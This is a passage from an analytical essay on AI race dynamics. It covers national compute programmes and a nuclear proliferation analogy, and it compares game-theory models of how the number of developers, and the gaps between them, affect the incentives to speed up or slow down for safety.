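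South Korea set a more ambitious target. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, and planned to drop teams in stages until two were left. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply the country with 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. A team that reaches 95 percent of the leading models' benchmark scores could still be many months behind, for the same reasons that lags are hard to measure.

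In 2024 India approved a five-year programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion, the amount Anthropic pays SpaceX in a month. By late 2025 the programme had about 38,000 chips, which start-ups and researchers could rent cheaply. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to put about ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) into a domestic AI developer over five years, while OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is almost eight times that amount.

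Switzerland never tried to compete. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, a sixteenth of the amount that would put a model on China's draft export list. The developers published the data and methods as well as the weights, so that others could check and reuse everything.

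The table compares the programmes by hardware. It counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s and assumes that the EU, Mistral and South Korea buy Blackwell-class chips.

| Programme | Chips | Share of OpenAI's compute at end of 2025 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's planned output for 2026 | 600,000 | 28 percent | Supply Chinese companies, some of them at the frontier |
| EU gigafactories | 600,000, from about 2028 | 88 percent | Independent use, some frontier training |
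| South Korean government | 50,000 | 7 percent | Close to the frontier |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 35,000 each | 5 percent each | Hosting and independent use |
| India | 38,000 of various types | About 2 percent | Independent use |
| Mistral | 13,800 | 2 percent | Independent use, some frontier research |
| EUROPA | 6,000 | 1 percent | Frontier in name, independent use in practice |
| Switzerland | About 10,000, shared with other science | Under 1 percent | Research and independent use |

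By April 2026, OpenAI had passed its goal of securing ten gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, although much of that capacity had not been built yet (OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

### Would transformative AI set off a wave?

People who expect many national projects reason that every government will want its own once it sees what AI can do. The past year partly tested this, as AI models began to lead a good part of the research at one company and broke into well-defended test networks. Governments responded with more money for computing, but outside the United States and China none has put up the tens of billions of dollars a year that a frontier developer now spends. So far, they are acting as users who want a second supplier. In a June report to the European Parliament, quoted by McNeil, the Commission expected European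 businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI.

Transformative AI would make some things easier for a late entrant. A state that lacks AI researchers could run copies of an open or stolen model instead, and it would see the danger of being left out much more clearly. But it would still need chips, which the largest developers are buying up, and time to build. The first working gigafactory comes about two years after the call for tenders, and at METR's current rate the length of task that AI can do would grow a hundredfold over that period. A state that waited for the first moment before ordering a data centre would probably miss the second, unless progress were slow.

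A government in a hurry would do better to take over an existing developer or existing data centres than to build from scratch. It could buy or seize a domestic developer, which would not change the number of competitors. It could also requisition foreign-owned data centres on its own soil, but it would then lose access to new American chips and to the engineers who maintain the chips already installed.

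### How far nuclear weapons are a guide

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), a Harvard discussion paper, counts 31 countries that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme and ten that got a weapon, including South Africa, which later gave up its arsenal.

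Most of the countries that tried hard to build nuclear weapons succeeded, so difficulty doesn't fully explain why so few have them. Many other countries had less reason to try, or more reason to stop. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb either. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

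Similar forces could limit the number of national AI projects. An ally with guaranteed access to the best American models has less need to build its own, and the United States can refuse to sell chips to a country it doesn't want in the race. Nuclear weapons also spread slowly. Nine countries followed the United States in building them over 61 years, or about one every seven years. If AI went from automated research to superintelligence within two or three years, that rate would give less than one new state competitor.

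AI programmes differ from nuclear weapons programmes in several ways, with mixed implications for the number of competitors. A nuclear programme has a fixed goal, so North Korea still gained a deterrent when it tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States. A country that reaches today's AI frontier in 2030, however, will have an old model. A state that cares about survival therefore has more reason to start early in AI, and less reason to start late. Because old capabilities get cheaper while the lead gets more expensive, many states will have strong AI but few will be able to compete for first place.

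The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is the role of private companies. Weapons-grade uranium never had much of a market, so each new nuclear state began with a decision by its government. At least seven AI developers reached or came close to the frontier mainly by selling products and raising money. AI can also be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, while stolen model weights work immediately on any suitable chips.

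The main lesson to draw from the history of nuclear weapons is that states with a motive to compete will not necessarily do so. One or two new state-backed competitors seem plausible before superintelligence, most likely a pooled European effort or a Gulf-funded one. A dozen would require cheap chips and slow progress at the frontier.

### Joint projects

Countries that cannot afford F alone could share it. Eighteen EU members have signed an agreement to buy gigafactory computing together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. France, Germany and the Commission also planned a joint non-profit for frontier research. The think tank CFG welcomed the plan's ambition and thought the non-profit would need a clear mission, strong security and leaders with both technical and political skill.

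Pooling lets more countries take part but leaves fewer projects. Suppose three leaders each hold 30 percent of the compute and ten countries each hold 1 percent. There are 13 projects, and the effective number is 3.7. If the ten countries merge their programmes, there are four projects and the effective number falls to 3.6. But 1 percent was too little to compete at the frontier, and 10 percent might be enough. If it is, the merger would raise the number of frontier competitors from three to four.

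Airbus shows that a state programme can create a major competitor. France and West Germany set it up in 1970 with government loans, other countries joined, and they accepted years of losses that a private company would hardly have tolerated. Without Airbus, Boeing might have had no large rival left. However, Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

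Partners in a joint project also want sites in their own countries in return for their money. The gigafactories will probably be spread across at least seven member states, and the largest sites need only 100,000 chips each. One such site would have 15 percent of the compute OpenAI had in 2025. Linking sites for a single training run is possible but harder, and every government would have to agree to give up its share during the run. The partners would also need rules on who may use the model, who guards the weights and who can order a halt. Those rules would slow the project and put it at a disadvantage against its competitors, although some people hope that a cautious public project could persuade the others to slow down too.

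## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety

A cautious public project would still add a competitor. In several formal models, an extra competitor makes the others hurry, as most people would expect, though the reasons differ between models. Another model gives nearly the opposite result. Comparing the models shows which facts about AI the effect depends on.

All of these models are games in the economist's sense. Each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work, based on what is best for itself given the others' choices. The outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. Researchers can add or remove a developer and see how the equilibrium changes.

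### When only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model, describes *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody uses their systems.

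A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

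ε × s × e / µ = ε / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If µ is larger than *e* × *n*, the teams choose total safety. With *e* and µ both at 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster, so they lose less by skimping on safety, while what they gain from it stays the same.

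Extra teams also raise the risk if every team knows the others' capabilities. The leading team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, and that lead is usually smaller when more teams compete.

The effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. The table uses the formula for that case, with enmity at 0.5. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

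| Importance of skill (µ) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 percent | 72 percent |
| 3 | 8 percent | 17 percent |
| 5 | 3 percent | 1 percent |

When skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. This exception probably doesn't describe AI today, because developers learn a lot about one another from public tests, even if they can't see unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to change the number of teams.

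### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A developer must divide its researchers and chips between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources devoted to safety lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

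Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI, including the chance of catastrophe, changes from positive to negative. The firms race even when there are more of them than this.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 600, and otherwise earns the winner 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600, a loss of 40. A firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the 20 percent chance of losing 600 but can't earn the 100, so its expected loss is 120. If its exit barely changes the risk, it does better by staying in. Dziuda gives this explanation in a summary from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). According to the summary, it may explain why some AI leaders warn about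 the technology while spending billions on it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument further. In its model, a catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and even a much worse catastrophe would deter nobody. That conclusion is too strong if a developer's own speed adds to the risk, because a company that believes it is one of three likely sources of a disaster has some selfish reason to be careful, though less than if it were the only one.

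Three of the policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine would change the number of competitors or what they have to work with.

Consolidation can help, because fewer firms put less of the industry's resources into speed.

Limits on resources, such as chips, always delay AGI, but their effect on its safety depends on the number of firms. If there are few, a firm with more resources spends enough of them on safety to lower the risk, so a limit would make AGI later but more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk, so a limit lowers it. Nobody knows whether today's field is above or below that number, so the effect of a chip limit is hard to predict. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety.

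A public project that puts safety first could also improve the outcome, even though it adds a competitor. It might reach AGI more safely, and it could encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris points to Switzerland as a country with a similar approach. But rivals will presumably take a public project into account only if it has a real chance of winning, and the Swiss model Apertus was never close to the frontier.

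### When two rivals are the worst case

A year before that paper came out, one of its authors had published a model in which extra competitors make the race safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has each developer decide how much restraint to impose on its technology. Less restraint makes a stronger product. But there is an unknown critical level, and if any developer goes past it, everyone suffers the catastrophe. If nobody does, developer *i* wins the prize with probability

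xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where *x* is the strength of each product and α measures how decisive an advantage is.

The risk depends only on the most reckless developer. Any developer that is more careful than that one weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally reckless. How reckless they become depends on the developer that most wants to win, even if the others would prefer to be more cautious.

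Going from one developer to two makes development much less safe, because a developer without rivals has no reason to take any risk. Adding more rivals after that improves safety. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so each developer has less to gain from recklessness. Its own loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, since it would lose everything no matter how many others did too.

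In Polborn's numerical example, when the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and a small advantage strongly affects who wins (α = 30), the chance of catastrophe falls as the number of developers rises. It is 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If an advantage matters much less (α = 3), the chance is below 7 percent in every case.

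The result holds only if the developer that most wants to win values the prize no more than it fears the catastrophe, and if the developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no developer can lower the risk by holding back alone. Ten competitors seem less able than two to trust one another to avoid that outcome, which would counteract the benefit of having more competitors.

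### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer a one-month delay would have to make the world before a developer would accept it. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for research on stronger models, puts 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

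Gan models danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers the monthly hazard, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems, which raises *H*. If safety research made no progress in the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down. In most of Gan's cases, safety research progresses fast enough to make delay worthwhile.

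The letters in the formula have the following meanings:

- *N* is the number of developers;
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a developer values a payoff that comes a month later (it has nothing to do with the *r* that measures returns to software research);
- *k* is contest sensitivity, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k;
- *P* is the prize for commercial leadership; and
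- *B* is what each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether it wins or not.

If *N* equal developers all arrived a month later, the cumulative hazard would fall by some amount *V*. Each developer is responsible for 1/*N* of the hazard, so if only one waits, the hazard falls by *V*/*N*. This raises the value of everything that developer hopes to receive by about the same proportion, because it is more likely to survive to receive it.

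The delay has two costs for the developer. Its payoff comes a month later, which makes it worth a fraction *r* less. It also becomes less likely to win. Its chance was 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that by about *k*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by the prize gives the expected loss, which is a fraction of the developer's total expected payoff, *P*/*N* + *B*:

[P × k(N − 1)/N²] / (P/N + B) = k(N − 1)P / [N(P + NB)]

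The developer accepts the month only if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)P / [N(P + NB)]

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the threshold:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)P / (P + NB)

If there are three developers, *r* is 0.25 percent, *k* is 0.075 and the prize is 3*B*, each developer expects to receive 2*B*, with *B* certain and a one-third chance of winning the prize. Delaying by a month lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent. Discounting brings the loss to 2.75 percent. Because the developer's delay removes only a third of *V*, *V* has to be about 8.3 percent to offset this loss.

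If one rule bound all three developers, they would accept a month of delay for a cut of only 0.25 percent. The threshold is 33 times as high when they compete. Under the rule, they would still arrive together, so none would lose its chance at the prize, and each month would remove the full *V*.

Both parts of the threshold rise with *N*. With an extra rival, each developer is responsible for less of the danger and has one more competitor from which it can take the prize.

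### What the formula implies in one scenario

Gan combines the threshold with assumptions about compute, safety research and danger. The table gives the results.

| Developers | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 percent | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Three | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
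| Four | 10.6 percent | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |
| Any number under one rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The 53 and 81 percent chances of catastrophe follow from Gan's choice of inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *k* so that three competing developers would spend half their compute on research. Four developers already spend 5 percent of their compute on safety and the rest on research, so adding a fifth developer makes no difference.

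The effects are considerably smaller if the starting risk is lower. If three racing developers faced a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a single rule for all of them would cut it to 3.8 percent, and their threshold for a month's delay would be 1.7 percent instead of 8.3 percent. The calibration fails when the starting risk is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then so small that discounting and the shared hazard would lead developers to spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest.

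The calibration also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. A shorter period has the same danger concentrated in fewer months, so rushing avoids more exposure. If *k* stays at 0.075, developers in a nine-month period put everything they can into research. They still race, but Gan can no longer match the speed he assumed for the race.

Contest sensitivity matters in this scenario as well as the number of developers. With three developers, halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer would bring. Making it easy for customers to switch to a later model might therefore improve safety as much as a merger would.

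### One rival or several

The next table compares three of the models. It shows Armstrong and colleagues' model in the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, with enmity and µ both at 1, and Polborn's in the example with α at 30. The models' parameters have nothing in common, so only the changes down each column are worth comparing.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn | Gan |
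|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 42 percent | 53 percent |
| 3 | 67 percent | 39 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 32 percent | 81 percent |

The models differ on the effect of adding a third or later developer, but in all of them adding the second makes by far the largest difference. This weakens the case for merging the American developers. Even if only one Chinese competitor remained, the merger would still leave two developers and most of the danger from racing.

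The models give different results for adding more rivals mainly because they add up the danger differently. In Polborn's model, one threshold applies to every developer, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. This assumption would fit a flaw in a method that all of them use. In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger at a given speed also stays the same as developers join, but each is responsible for a smaller part of it and so has less reason to slow down.

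Gan also considers the possibility that every developer brings its own danger. This seems more realistic if catastrophe means losing control of a particular AI system, since seven such systems offer more chances of failure than three. He fixes each developer's hazard at a third of the original total, and the threshold becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)P / (P + NB)

The part that comes from the contest is 6.8 percent with two developers, 7.5 with three, 7.2 with four and 6.8 with five. It peaks at three because adding developers has two opposing effects. More of the prize would otherwise go to rivals, which makes speed more attractive, but the prize also becomes a smaller part of what the whole industry stands to gain. Beyond three, each developer may therefore race slightly less hard.

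The total danger can still grow. Five developers create 1.67 times the cumulative hazard of three working at the same speed, so each would have to cut its own hazard by 40 percent to keep the total unchanged. In Gan's scenario, a slightly lower threshold doesn't achieve that cut, and total risk rises with each developer he adds, up to the five he tested. He has not proved that it always rises.

So a larger field could reduce the race pressure on each company and still increase the danger to everyone else. Even if Polborn's argument about incentives is right, it matters whether the developers' failures would have a common cause.

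### Sharing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, complete openness ends the race without removing any competitors. If every developer publishes each finding about capability immediately, they all work from the same frontier and arrive on the same day. Each developer's research also speeds up the whole group and adds to the danger from the whole group in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs all of the danger against its own impatience, and its threshold falls to *r*, or 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

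Today's open-weight releases fall well short of this. A developer that publishes four months late keeps a four-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.35 at *k* = 0.075. Research that it never publishes gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign developers can use the published findings without publishing their own.

This result is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams race most safely when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. They studied what happens when teams learn who is ahead, which can make a close second take more risks. In Gan's case the teams share the capability itself, so nobody is ahead. A public leaderboard without public methods lets developers see who is ahead without sharing the capability.

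A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. That is still a large improvement for one company to make, but the company gives up much of its chance at the prize.

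Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that others will follow one firm's example, because in their model competitors respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, the response depends on the number of developers, *N*. Rivals also slow down if *P*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals don't react. With four it is 8, so at the same ratio they would speed up. One developer's restraint may therefore be more likely to slow the others when there are few of them, which would favor consolidation even if having fewer competitors didn't in itself make them more careful.

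The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in Gan's model, because it sets up audits and controls but lets every company choose its speed. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent if every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5. The developers would offset part of the gain by putting all their remaining compute into research. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If productivity rose by 25 percent, the risk would be 63 percent at unchanged speeds, but developers would work faster, which would bring it to 66 percent.

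This judgement is about incentives, not the accord's quality. The model contains no auditors, so it can't show whether they would catch a dangerous system before release.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Race pressure doesn't always push developers to launch early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a new AI system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release shows whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. The rival also learns about the safety of its own system, because AI systems are similar and may share faults.

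In a simple case, again with invented numbers, a system has a one in five chance of being unsafe, and the two firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. A firm alone in the market earns 1 in each period from a safe system and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one. An early release therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 − 0.9). Private tests would reveal any fault, so the firms would earn more in total if both waited.

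But a firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later. If it keeps 70 percent instead of half, it gains 0.2 in the second period whenever the systems are safe, or 0.16 on average. That is more than the 0.1 it expects to lose, so both firms release early. If the first firm keeps only 55 percent, the average gain is 0.04 and both wait. At 60 percent, the average gain is 0.08 and either outcome is possible, because each firm will release early only if it expects the other to. The paper calls this last case a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

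If private tests are unreliable, competition can delay release instead of speeding it up. Each firm wants to see what happens to the other's system before releasing its own, so one or both may wait longer than would maximise their combined profit. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the firms move from racing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither would release early even if they decided together.

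When firms' systems are more alike, a rival's release is a better test of a firm's own system, which favours waiting. But it is also more likely that both systems are safe and that the firms will have to share the market later, which makes it more valuable to be first. Distillation and copied methods probably make developers' systems more alike, so they could strengthen either motive.

Waiting longer than is best for the firms' profits is not necessarily bad for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would harm society very badly, it is best in most cases if nobody releases early.

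Developers can benefit from waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes only if the faulty system can be withdrawn before it does further damage. That is often realistic for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or an agent that deletes files. Waiting would not help against a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, since the developer who waited would suffer the same catastrophe. The chance to learn from others' mistakes should therefore restrain developers less when the systems being built could not be withdrawn.

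### A laboratory test

Experiments could show whether players behave as these models predict, but few have more than two competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a racing game in groups of up to five. In each round, a player moves forward one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. The race ends without warning after at least five rounds. The player in front wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk rises with its share of unsafe rounds.

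In groups of three to five, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between language models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because some models could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. The experiment is even weaker evidence of how a company's board would behave.

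### What the models leave out

All of these models measure danger by the chance of an accident or a loss of control. They leave out the harm that people could do with a superintelligence that obeyed them, so a single developer looks safest almost by assumption. Forethought opposed a single project mainly because it would concentrate power, and these results don't address that objection. Someone who fears a coup as much as an accident could accept the mathematics and still prefer three developers to one.

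The number of developers is also fixed from the start, but in reality it changes with the speed of the race. A faster race costs more, which can drive out a developer that lacks funding, and it may frighten a government into starting its own project. A model with a fixed *N* can compare a field of three developers with a field of four, but it cannot show which of them a race would lead to.

The effect of removing a competitor also depends on what happens to its compute. In Gan's model, each developer has its own compute, so when three become two, the third one's chips disappear, as in a bankruptcy where nobody buys the data centres. In a merger, the chips stay in the race, so the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which assumes a fixed pool of resources, is a better guide. It also predicts less racing after a merger, but Gan's figures of 75 and 53 percent would not apply, because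 the two remaining developers would have more compute than he assumes.

Gan's calculation of what developers want leaves out money from customers, which Anthropic and OpenAI depend on to pay for their next models. A developer in his model could stretch the period to 69 months without worrying about its lenders. Real investors might not wait that long, so a common rule would probably have to allow some progress. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, compared with 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under a rule with no such limit.

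Most of the models also have each developer choose its speed or caution only once, at the start. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can watch one another, reward restraint and punish a rival that breaks a promise, which is usually easier for two companies than for seven. A small group could therefore be safer than these models suggest, as long as its members can see what the others are doing.

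Finally, Gan and Polborn assume that developers start out equally strong, but real ones are months apart, so the leader and the follower may want different things. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a pattern in which the follower always races at full speed, while the leader pauses once it has gone too far beyond what safety research can handle.

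## How the distance between rivals changes race pressure

Two developers at the same level may race harder than five that are years apart, so counting competitors isn't enough to measure race pressure. When developers are years apart, skipping a safety test to save a month would hardly change who wins, so none of them would gain much by it.

Gan's formula for the contest gives a rough idea of how much distance matters. If one of two rivals wins with probability *p*, another month of head start raises that probability by about

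k × p × (1 − p)

where *k* is contest sensitivity. The gain is the same for the leader and the follower, and it is largest when they are level. The table gives it in percentage points, first for the sensitivity Gan used and then for a much higher one.

| Lead | Value of a month if it multiplies the odds by 1.08 | Value of a month if it multiplies the odds by 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 points | 12.5 points |
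| 4 months | 1.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 12 months | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

Even a year's lead barely eases race pressure at Gan's value, while a four-month lead cuts it by more than half at the higher value. Automated research probably makes each month of lead count for more, so the distance between rivals should matter more after transformative AI than it does now.

### What a lead does to the leader and the follower

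A long lead leaves time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued, and the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses the time that way. A real leader could instead use that time to get further ahead.

A follower facing a large lead may take more risks, because it would probably lose if it were careful, or it may give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models two states that divide their effort between speed and safety. The weaker state tends to cut more corners on safety. But when a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner, states gain less by cutting corners, and most invest more in safety unless they are close to their rival.

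Hostility between rivals also affects race pressure. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state would use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A capable follower that regards the leader as a bitter enemy may not wait. A long American lead might therefore reduce the pressure on a French developer but increase it on a Chinese one.

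A reckless follower endangers everyone else more if a losing system can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that it cannot. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that the losers' precautions also affect the risk of disaster, and found that the danger usually grew as those precautions mattered more, because losers tend to be weaker and less careful and each side relies on the other to provide some of the safety. Their assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a follower's system could escape its developer's control without being the best in the world.

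### Two firms that can change speed at any time

Most race models let developers choose their speed once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change theirs at any moment, to anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a firm at full speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and the risk may grow the further that firm exceeds it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

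Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much its rival's progress hurts it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In an example with invented numbers, α is 0.6, β is 0.4, *g* is one half, and both firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. A year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 82 percent and lowers its rival's by a third. If both race, each firm's profit grows 22 percent a year. If the hazard is constant above the safety level, the outcome depends on how high the hazard is.

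| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Equilibrium for two level firms |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 (about a 10 percent chance of disaster a year) | Both race |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Either both race or both keep to the speed of safety research |
| Above 0.3 (about 26 percent a year) | Both can keep to the speed of safety research, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. More danger makes the firms more careful here, because each can lower the risk by slowing down if the other follows. Faster safety research also helps by lowering the cutoffs. If it advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, they would fall to 0.04 and 0.12, and a hazard of 0.2 would be enough to rule out permanent racing.

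In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer to go slowly together, but neither can bring that about alone. The threat of a race can keep both at the safe speed if each firm stays there as long as the other does and races forever if it doesn't.

The firms may also start with capability already above the safe level. If neither is ahead, their choice depends on how long safety research would need to catch up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, both firms pause if it would need less than about 19 months. If it would need longer, they race, because waiting would cost them too much profit and leave them in danger for too long. So if the firms let capability get too far ahead of safety research, they may not slow down at all.

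### When one firm is ahead

In the equilibrium where firms slow down, the follower develops AI at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Its work adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. The leader either slows down and lets the follower catch up, or keeps racing. Under some risk profiles, it races for a while and then pauses.

The formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* give the longest lead that the leader in the example would be willing to give up. The table measures the lead as the time the follower would need at full speed to reach the leader's current level.

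| Time safety research needs to catch up | Longest lead the leader gives up |
|---|---|
| None | 16 months |
| 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 4 months |
| 19 months or more | None |

A leader with a long enough lead keeps racing, contrary to the usual argument that a long lead makes room for safety. If it slowed down, its profit would shrink while the follower caught up, and a longer lead would prolong that period. A leader that is only slightly ahead would soon reach the point where both firms go slowly together.

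The two views assume different rewards for being ahead. If the race ends when someone reaches superintelligence, a developer needs to be ahead only at the finish and can use the rest of its lead for safety. In this model, the race has no finish, and a developer earns more the further ahead it is at any point. Today's competition for customers looks more like the second case, though the last months before superintelligence might look more like the first.

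The model has only two firms, and neither can put its own resources into safety research. In reality, a leader could do that during a pause, which would make a long lead more useful than it appears in the table. If followers also created dangers, a long lead would be less useful, because a leader's pause would no longer make the world safe.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and information has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take more risks. The second effect is stronger if small advantages are decisive. Otherwise, the first is usually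 stronger, and publishing capabilities then makes the race safer.

Public tests now place the three leading American developers close together, and knowing this probably increases the pressure on them. Tests that showed a rival far behind might reassure them. But people don't always slow down when they learn that a rival is out of the race. The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear of a German bomb, and tested its first one two months after Germany surrendered.

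Information also lets rivals check that others are keeping a promise, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only when a new model comes out, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly breaks a slowdown can then race for the whole delay before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead. With the same example numbers and a yearly hazard of 0.2, the slowdown holds for delays of up to almost three years. The limit falls to six months at a hazard of 0.12 and three months at 0.11. Below 0.1, the slowdown fails even if the firms see each other's progress immediately.

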